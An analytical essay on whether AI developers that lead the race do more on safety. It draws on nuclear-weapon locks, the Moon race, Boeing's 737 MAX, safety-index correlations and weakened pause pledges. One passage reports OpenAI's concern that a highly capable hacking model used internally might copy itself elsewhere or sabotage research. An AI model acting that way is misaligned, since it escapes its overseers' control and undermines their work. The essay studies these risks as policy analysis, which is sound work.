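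The Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons in storage during the same years. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how specialist crews kept the warheads in separate depots, at first as unassembled components. The early long-range missiles stood ready without warheads, and there is no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons. The Soviet record is fragmentary, although Podvig thinks that the most serious incidents are known. The Soviet Union was cautious partly because its first weapons were complicated to assemble and its first missiles could not stay ready for long. At this stage it resembled the weak follower in Stafford and colleagues' model, which is harmless until it catches up.

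The US locks came next. These were permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Members of Congress had warned that US weapons in Europe were poorly guarded. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, President Kennedy stopped sending more until there were plans to fit locks. In June 1962, he ordered them for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those for US forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). Congress kept up the pressure. In a letter about postponed hearings, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy insisted that it had not lost interest in "the whole permissive link problem".

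Pressure from Congress and fear of losing control explain the timing of the locks better than the US lead does. The United States had a large lead in 1962, as the position version would predict, but it had the same lead when it hesitated over locks for Minuteman, its new long-range missile at home. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off that decision until a feasibility report was ready. The lead therefore cannot explain why weapons in Europe got locks first. The difference was that an ally might seize a weapon in Europe, or a disturbed soldier might try to fire one. The military also resisted locks, arguing that no device could make weapons both safer and quicker to use.

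The United States ended the airborne patrols because of accidents. It cut back the flights after a bomber crash scattered plutonium over Palomares, Spain, in January 1966, and stopped them after another bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. By then it also had enough missiles to need the bombers less, so it lost fairly little by giving up the patrols.

Soviet nuclear forces became more dangerous as the Soviet Union caught up with the United States. In the second half of the 1960s, it put missiles in silos with their warheads attached and handed them to missile crews. Podvig writes that it paid little attention through the 1960s to controlling such forces, and that locks came "much later" than its first weapons. This is the rising half of a safety Kuznets curve. Yet the Soviet Union began to work on control while it was still catching up. Its designers aimed to make an unauthorised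 launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, and its planners rejected a policy of launching on warning alone. The simplest explanation is that missiles ready to fire at once needed controls that warheads in a depot did not.

By 1991 the Soviet Union was poorer than the United States and close to collapse, but some of its safeguards were stricter. According to two experts cited in the Los Angeles Times (1991), all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks. They also said that Soviet missiles carried explosive charges that could destroy them after a mistaken launch, while US missiles carried them only on test flights. Neither version of the hypothesis predicts this. Soviet leaders had always kept tight political control over the armed forces, which gave them their own reason to want locks.

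The United States also wanted its rival to have locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior lawyer at the Defense Department, described the American locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt its own. The United States later declined to share the technology with China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the complexity of the device helps explain why countries share such technology in some cases and not others. A rival can copy a simple idea from a description, but a complex device requires scientists from the two countries to work together closely, and they may reveal how their weapons work. If AI follows this pattern, a leading developer may readily publish the idea of a safety test but withhold a safeguard that exposes how its model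 works.

### The Moon race

The Soviet Union took safety risks while it led the early space race. In October 1964 it flew three cosmonauts in a capsule adapted from a one-person design, without spacesuits or a way to escape a failed launch. The United States was about to start flying its two-person Gemini spacecraft, and the Soviet Union wanted to fly a multi-person crew first. The race models predict this behavior from a narrow leader.

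Gemini then flew ten crews in 1965 and 1966, while the Soviet Union flew nobody between March 1965 and the end of 1966. By the start of 1967 the United States was probably ahead, and NASA had plenty of money, with a budget that had peaked in 1966 at more than 4 percent of federal spending. On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a test on the launch pad and killed three astronauts. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at high pressure, left a lot of flammable material inside, and used a hatch that took at least 90 seconds to open. Earlier spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a fire, which made the danger easy to ignore.

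Three months after the Apollo 1 fire, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. All three uncrewed tests of the spacecraft had gone badly wrong. One capsule destroyed itself, one rocket exploded on the pad, and the third capsule came back with a hole burned through its heat shield. By most accounts, Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular flight after two years without one. They knew about their rival's accident, but it did not make them wait.

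Both programmes became more careful after losing crew members of their own. NASA flew no crew for about 20 months. It fitted a hatch that opened in seconds, replaced flammable materials, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the pad. Congress also created an outside panel to advise NASA on safety. The Soviet Union flew no crew for 18 months and carried out several more uncrewed tests. Accidents explain this timing far better than position in the race or money, since the leader and the follower stopped within three months of each other and neither had just become richer. Each pause also made it easier for the other side to wait. Komarov's death let NASA take its time with less fear of losing the race.

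That fear returned in 1968. In September a Soviet spacecraft carried tortoises around the Moon, and American intelligence thought cosmonauts might follow within months. The lunar lander was late, so in December NASA sent Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without one. It was the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, which had suffered several engine failures on its previous flight in April. NASA had studied those failures and believed it had fixed them, but it skipped another uncrewed test that it might otherwise have run.

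The Soviet Union could have risked a crew to get around the Moon first, but it kept its cosmonauts on the ground after its next uncrewed capsule lost air pressure and crashed on landing in November. Unlike the losing students in the laboratory tournaments, it had a reason not to take that risk, because another dead crew would have done it more harm than coming second.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with new engines that would burn about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace its 737, which first flew in 1967. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. It also agreed to buy 100 Boeing 737s with new engines, a version that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched that version, the 737 MAX, six weeks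 later. It entered service in 2017, 16 months after the A320neo.

The larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. During development, Boeing's engineers gave MCAS about four times as much power to move the tail, but they let it act on a single sensor. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, and its pilot manuals left MCAS out.

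In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. The plane crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing sent pilots instructions and began work on new software, but airlines kept flying the 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated internally that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash with the same cause killed 157 people. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the FAA grounded it two days after that. When the FAA let it fly again 20 months later, MCAS compared two sensors and could push the nose down only once each time it activated, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

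Of the three races, Boeing's with Airbus best supports the idea that companies neglect safety when they are behind. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the 737 MAX's schedule at the expense of safety. Lack of money was not the reason, because Boeing spent more than $40 billion on buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. Regulation also shaped how Boeing neglected safety. The rules made it much cheaper to change an old design than to certify a new one, and the FAA had handed much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Even without competition from Airbus, Boeing would have had some reason to avoid new training requirements.

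Boeing's 787 slightly weakens the case that a company's competitive position affects its investment in safety. Boeing was years ahead of Airbus with the 787, a larger airliner that entered service in 2011, but still did not test its batteries well enough. In January 2013, batteries on two of the aircraft overheated badly within ten days of each other, and the FAA grounded the 787 for three months. Nobody died, and a battery fault is hard to compare with the hidden power of MCAS.

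The crashes did not make Boeing careful for long, either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

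## Comparing AI companies at one time: do those ahead do more on safety?

Comparisons of how careful AI companies are rely on expert judgement and company disclosures, because AI companies have no accident rate like an airline's. The most thorough is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition covers five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and one French company (Mistral).

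### How the index is made

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses and treats risks |
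| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very powerful AI, published safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published specifications, voluntary commitments, positions on new laws |

For this edition they used company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not.

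Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. One of them, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the race models described earlier. The experts graded against a fixed standard, so every company could have done well. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains.

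The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed, and the scores come without a margin of error. Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 are effectively a tie. No company did well. The highest score, Anthropic's 2.66, is a C+. In existential safety, the domain closest to the catastrophic risks in the race models, the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed.

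### The correlation with capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of many models, and results on harder benchmarks are more informative about a model's general capability. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a rough way to convert a gap in points into months. The table uses each company's best released model as of 3 June 2026. In the last column, d is the difference between a company's two ranks.

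| Company | Capability | Months behind | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0 | 1 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 157.7 | 3 | 2 | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 154.6 | 6 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 153.6 | 7 | 4 | 0.87 | 6 | 4 |
| Meta | 152.6 | 8 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 152.1 | 8 | 6 | 0.65 | 7 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 150.9 | 9 | 7 | 0.88 | 5 | 4 |
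| DeepSeek | 149.2 | 11 | 8 | 0.47 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 142.5 | 16 | 9 | 0.33 | 9 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n companies, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The last column adds up to 12, and n(n² − 1) is 9 × 80 = 720, so the correlation is 1 − 72/720 = 0.90. If the rankings of nine companies were unrelated, a correlation above about 0.7 or below about −0.7 would occur by chance only 5 percent of the time, so 0.90 is well above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

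Errors in the capability scores probably do not explain the result. The margins of error overlap for several companies in the middle of the table, and Meta moves ahead of Alibaba in Epoch AI's August data. Swapping those two raises the correlation to 0.93. Even if the companies ranked third to seventh were in the order least favourable to the hypothesis, the correlation would be 0.65, just below the threshold.

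Using a different measure of capability changes the result more. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the order in March 2026 was Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. For these six companies, the correlation between capability and safety scores is 0.60 using Arena and 0.94 using Epoch AI's scores. The Arena correlation is lower mainly because xAI ranks second there but has one of the lowest safety scores.

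Earlier ratings also give weaker results. Fortune (2025) lists the order of eight companies in the index's Winter 2025 edition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again came first, followed by xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. With the best models released by the end of November 2025, the correlation is 0.71, which is below the threshold of 0.74 for eight companies. With those released by the end of October, it is 0.76, just above the threshold.

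In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025), a separate rating by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Anthropic 27 percent, Google DeepMind 21, OpenAI 17, Meta 5, xAI 3 and DeepSeek 1. The comparison excludes Microsoft, which scored 3 percent, because it relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Anthropic was then about four months behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's scale, and xAI was second because it had released Grok 4 four days earlier.

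| Safety rating | Capability measure | Companies | Correlation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Epoch AI | 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Arena | 6 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | Epoch AI | 8 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Epoch AI | 6 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Without Grok 4, the last correlation would be 0.54. All four correlations are positive, but only the first clearly passes the test. The July 2025 result also counts against the claim that only leaders invest in safety, because the highest-rated company was a follower.

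### Two groups of companies

Much of the correlation of 0.90 comes from the gap between the top three companies and the other six. If we kept those two groups but shuffled the order at random within each, the average correlation would still be 0.68, close to the threshold for statistical significance. Among the lower six alone, the correlation is 0.71, below the 0.89 needed for significance with six companies. The data are therefore clear evidence that three companies are both more capable and more careful than the rest, but much weaker evidence that each step up in capability brings more safety.

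The size of the gaps also fits the position version of the hypothesis poorly. Google DeepMind was only about a month ahead of Alibaba but scored more than twice as high on safety. A one-month lead is unlikely to explain so large a difference, especially since Google DeepMind was itself six months behind OpenAI.

No company had the kind of lead that the position version requires. OpenAI was about three months ahead of Anthropic by released models. Anthropic also had the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, which the Future of Life Institute describes as the strongest model at the time. Counting it would put Anthropic first in both rankings and raise the correlation to 0.92. When the top two are this close, most of the race models predict that the leader will behave much like the company just behind it. The scores cannot show what a company with a two-year lead would do.

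### Disclosure and the need for tests

The five companies that answered the survey are the five with the highest safety scores. A careful company may be more willing to answer questions about its safety work, but answering also helps its score directly, because it gives the experts more evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The institute organised that statement, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the institute.

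Companies choose what to disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one. A developer that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing would get a low grade. This could skew the comparison, because a company selling expensive services to cautious businesses has a commercial reason to publish its safety work, whether or not it does more of that work than its rivals.

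The current harms domain depends less on disclosure, since outsiders can run benchmarks and report incidents. Its grades have a correlation of 0.82 with capability, so disclosure does not fully explain the link between capability and safety grades. The companies rank differently in this domain, though, with Z.ai and Alibaba (both C−) ahead of Meta (D−). The experts also warned that benchmark scores miss much of the harm that chatbots do, such as the deaths over which families have sued OpenAI and Google.

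Leaders may also do more safety work because their models are more dangerous. In its survey answers, OpenAI wrote that once a model is very good at hacking, even using it inside the company is risky, because it might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. OpenAI was therefore speeding up its work on tests and safeguards. A company whose best model cannot do these things has less to test. Its low grade for risk assessment could reflect a weaker model as much as a weaker commitment to safety. The grade might rise as the company's models improved, even if it never overtook a competitor.

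### Nationality and wealth

The five American companies average 1.78 on safety, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Some of this difference may come from how each country regulates AI. Chinese law requires companies to file information about their algorithms and assess security before they launch a service, while American companies more often publish voluntary commitments. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but an assessment filed with a regulator is still harder to grade than a published one.

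xAI shows that being American is not enough to earn a good score. It got 0.65, less than Z.ai or Alibaba, and the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta, in the same country and with almost the same capability score, got 1.32. Nationality cannot explain that difference, and neither can position. The survey may explain some of it, because Meta answered and xAI, for the first time since the first edition, did not.

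Mistral is less useful for testing whether a company's nationality affects its safety score. It had the lowest score although the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, so strict rules at home evidently do not guarantee a good score. But Mistral was also about 16 months behind OpenAI, further than any other company in the index, and it did not answer the survey. Either of these could explain its low score, as could its size or its leaders' views. The experts noted that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI.

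Among the five American companies, the order by capability is almost the same as the order by safety, and the correlation is again 0.90. This is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, because with only five companies the two orders would have to match exactly.

Wealth does not explain the ranking well either. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*), but its projected operating profit for the second quarter was only $559 million (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*). Google and Meta earn many times that much and scored lower. xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company and is called SpaceXAI in *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), also has a rich owner and got a failing grade. Lack of money more plausibly explains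 the low scores of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are much smaller.

### Papers, staff and computing power

The index mostly grades practices, and none of its 37 indicators measures the share of a company's budget or computing power that goes to safety. The closest thing to a direct measure of effort is a count of research papers relevant to extreme risks, such as papers on how to supervise very capable models or how they work internally. Stein-Perlman compiled the original list of papers, and the institute's staff added more companies and extended it to May 2026.

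From 2023 on, Anthropic published 46 such papers, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. The list has none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The top three companies published 90 percent of the papers, and the correlation between the number of papers a company published and its capability is 0.89.

A count of papers gives a short note the same weight as a year's work. It also leaves out research that companies keep private or build straight into products, as the experts credited Z.ai with doing. And it measures total output rather than the share of a company's resources that goes to safety, so Google DeepMind's 40 papers do not show how much the company prioritized safety.

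The papers do help to test whether followers do less only because their models are weaker. Mistral's best model in June 2026 had about the same capability score as o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. OpenAI had published 14 papers on the list by the end of 2024, while Mistral had published none by May 2026. Alibaba's best model scored about the same as Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Google DeepMind had published 33 papers by the end of 2025, while Alibaba had published 4 by May 2026. So the leaders had published much more research when their own models were at the followers' current level.

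Some evidence suggests that followers' models are less safe than the leaders', so followers don't seem to be making up for a lack of safety research by copying the leaders' safeguards. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst, and several followers release their models this way. But these models could be less safe because their weights were released or because they are less capable, rather than because their developers do too little safety research.

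Information about staff is much poorer. The survey asked each company how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes. Anyone who compares the companies' safety staff has to guess from job titles and authors' names.

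Some spending on outside research is public. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, and a Google DeepMind fund distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but that covers health research as well as protection against AI risks. None of these figures measures a company's internal spending on safety.

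| Measure of effort | What is known | How good the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | A count for all nine companies | Outsiders' count of published work |
| Safety staff | "10+" at Z.ai | The company's own figure; guesses for the rest |
| Funding for outside research | Amounts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Disclosed, but excludes internal work |
| Share of computing power | No figure in the index | Guesses, such as the 5 percent that Gan assumes |

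Other safety ratings are weaker confirmation than they seem because they share evidence with the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second in 2025, with xAI last of the five companies it scored. But the institute bases the index's safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its count of papers started from AI Lab Watch. If SaferAI had overlooked a company's work, the institute might well have missed it too.

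Companies that are behind also make some safety commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework, including four that are not close to the most capable companies: Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. Publishing a framework is weak evidence of effort, because writing one costs far less than running a large research team. Mistral signed an international pledge to produce a framework but had not published one when the institute collected its evidence.

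On some questions, a follower reports a stricter rule than the leader. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its written policy requires it to notify a regulator promptly if testing shows that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI, the leader as measured by released models, said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

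## Following AI companies over time: what happened to safety when positions changed

The leading AI companies have changed rank several times since 2023, so their histories can show whether safety effort changes with rank, which a ranking on one date cannot. The histories are short, though, and no company publishes the share of its budget or computing power that goes to safety each year. Most of the evidence concerns promises, tests and the timing of releases.

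### OpenAI and the 20 percent promise

OpenAI's lead was widest in 2023. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about six months testing it and making it safer, and released it in March 2023. No rival model clearly matched GPT-4 for about a year. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

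The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, which would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, an amount equal to 20 percent in 2023 would be 5 percent in 2025 and 1.25 percent in 2027.

Even so, OpenAI apparently did not deliver it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never given it close to 20 percent. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

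Rivals had caught up by then. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed GPT-4 on Arena in March 2024, and OpenAI retook first place in April with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, about a month before the team ended. The timing partly fits the position version, since OpenAI made a large promise during a wide lead and broke it after that lead had gone. But if Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI was already refusing the requests while well ahead. Sutskever had also helped OpenAI's board remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. That quarrel might have ended the team regardless of what rivals did.

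OpenAI's testing time is better evidence for the position version. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week with o3, OpenAI's next major model, compared with months for GPT-4. Altman had said in January that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in earlier years. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which probably explains part of the change. A company that releases a model every few months also can't spend six months testing each one, but close rivals are one reason to release models that often.

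In the same month, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also said it would stay more protective than the rival.

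OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. The newer clause covers careless rivals, so OpenAI could in principle honour both. But the newer clause lets OpenAI relax a rule to stay in a race, whereas the charter would have it drop out. OpenAI adopted the newer clause three weeks after Google had released a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a day before releasing o3.

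### Anthropic before it caught up

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude in 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is a form of the position version, because Anthropic held Claude back when a release would have moved the frontier and deployed it after rivals had moved the frontier anyway.

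Anthropic's later record fits this pattern less well. In September 2023, when it was clearly behind OpenAI, Anthropic published the first safety framework of any major AI company. TIME's *Dario Amodei*, a profile of Anthropic's chief executive, describes how OpenAI and Google DeepMind later made similar commitments. OpenAI did so in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic therefore acted before the leader, which refutes the claim that only leaders invest in safety. In May 2025, still behind OpenAI, it also tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because of the model's capability rather than the company's rank. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

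By April 2026 Anthropic had the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from general release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos could write working attacks on software for as little as $50 per run. Withholding it fits the position version, since a leader can delay a product with less risk of falling behind. But the danger would have been a reason to withhold it in any position, and the delay was short, as Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, in June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended, citing national security.

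Amodei argues that a safety-minded company should want to lead because it can then pull others "upward with more force" through the staff it attracts and the methods it publishes. Amodei concedes a real tension, because being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, so a follower with these beliefs has a reason to invest in safety early. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Other evidence supports this in at least one case, in which Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its model.

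### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened. The two companies had different owners, products and positions in the AI race, so the shared deadline explains the timing far better than their positions do.

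Google took the lead in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but published the safety report about three weeks after the model's first release, which it described as experimental. When Google took the lead again in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, it published a separate report on severe risks in the same month. Taking the lead had not made Google more open about safety the first time, so something else probably explains the improvement.

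xAI came close to the front in July 2025 with Grok 4 and published no safety report at launch. Six weeks later it published one, along with the final version of its framework, which was about three months overdue. Reviewers for the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, also from the Future of Life Institute, recommended that xAI allow more testing before its next release than it had for Grok 4.

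Of the six companies in AI Lab Watch's July 2025 comparison, xAI ranked second on Epoch AI's capability scale and Meta ranked last. By June 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to fifth. The table compares when each company's position and safety effort changed.

| Company | Change of position | Change in safety effort | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loses its wide lead by March 2024 | Refuses its Superalignment team computing power, then ends the team in May 2024 | Probably the refusals |
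| Anthropic | Has the strongest model by April 2026 | Publishes a framework in September 2023 and tightens safeguards in May 2025 | Safety effort |
| Google DeepMind | Takes the lead in March 2025 | Publishes a framework in May 2024 | Safety effort |
| Meta | Rises from sixth to fourth of six by June 2026 | Publishes a framework in February 2025 | Safety effort |
| xAI | Reaches second place in July 2025 | Publishes its final framework in August 2025 | Position |

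Only xAI published its framework after rising in rank, and it had promised the framework long before. OpenAI published its framework while it was ahead, and the other companies published theirs while they were behind. But a framework costs little, so these dates are better evidence of when companies made commitments than of when they spent money on safety.

### Index scores before and after

The AI Safety Index allows a more systematic comparison because the institute kept it largely the same between editions. The Winter 2025 edition covers evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the Summer 2026 edition covers evidence up to about seven months later. Both use the same grading scale and six domains, and they share 35 indicators. The summer edition added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Six experts served on both panels, two left after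 the winter edition, and one joined for the summer edition.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
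| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |

The average change was −0.16. Relative to that average, Meta gained 0.38 and xAI lost 0.36, so Meta overtook xAI in both capability and safety. This is the closest match to the hypothesis in the two editions. The new indicators do not explain it, because xAI failed the current harms domain both times, so its fall came from other domains, and Meta's total rose even though its current harms grade got worse.

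The survey might explain this, since Meta answered it for the first time in 2026 and xAI stopped answering. DeepSeek's score fell by as much as xAI's even though DeepSeek hadn't changed whether it answered, which suggests that the panel had become less generous to companies with little evidence to show. Meta and xAI were also both about eight months behind OpenAI in June 2026, so neither was near the front. The position version gives no clear reason for a company that is far behind to become more careful when it catches up slightly.

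The top three companies' scores barely changed. Anthropic's score changed by only 0.01 points, even though it went from behind OpenAI to having the strongest unreleased model. In risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+. The gap between the top three and the other five companies widened from 1.28 to 1.48 points only because the other five fell further. The wider gap alone could give the false impression that the leaders had become more careful.

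These flat scores also count against the simple idea that companies invest more in safety as they get richer. The leading companies were growing quickly, but their grades on a fixed standard did not improve. However, seven months is a short time, and the index does not measure spending, so a company could have doubled its safety budget and kept the same grade.

### Weaker promises to pause

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. According to the institute, one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

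In their own documents, the companies cite rivals as the main reason. Anthropic argued in its revised policy of February 2026 that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would pause development or deployment, or take further precautions, if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, because society would be protected only if all of them did. OpenAI's clause is narrower, making its safeguards depend on rivals only after one of them has released a dangerous system.

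The three reasons make sense for each company alone but are risky if every company acts on them. Suppose Alder may relax its safeguards until they are just stronger than Birch's, and Birch may relax its own until they are just stronger than a third company's. The third company, the least careful, then sets the standard for all three, even though Alder's and Birch's safeguards each stay slightly stronger than a competitor's.

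Conditional promises can also encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, each firm holds back because it expects the other to do the same, and an unconditional promise to pause would give a rival no reason to slow down. Anthropic's policy includes a similar conditional clause, which says it will match competitors if they can all show that their most capable systems are safe. The clauses from OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly describe when a company may do less.

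The leaders' weakening of their pledges does not clearly contradict the idea that leaders become more careful, because the top three companies were within about six months of one another in June 2026, and most race models predict little extra caution when leads are that small. The reasons the companies gave are also close to the mechanism behind the position version, in which competition makes it harder for developers to be cautious. A developer with a two-year lead might have kept its pledge.

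One problem with this defence is that Meta also weakened its pledge, while about eight months behind. Companies in quite different positions made the same change, so rank alone cannot explain it. The difficulty of keeping the promise may explain it better. A promise to pause is easy to keep while a company's models are harmless, but becomes harder to keep as they approach the danger threshold. If this explanation is right, every company would want to weaken its promise at about the same level of capability, wherever it stood in the race.

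The retreat is harder to reconcile with the wealth version. All four companies were richer when they weakened their pledges than when they made them. They may have cut other safety work less, or even increased it, but a richer company should at least find it easier to pay for a pause.

### Calls for a slower pace

AI companies were already talking about slowing down before the security incidents of summer 2026. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that on 2 June OpenAI proposed a federal framework for the most capable AI. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that the US government had expertise and classified intelligence that no company could replicate. That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency rules, which had felt like all that was possible, were insufficient.

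Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. No company promised to go first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that these calls applied only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify.

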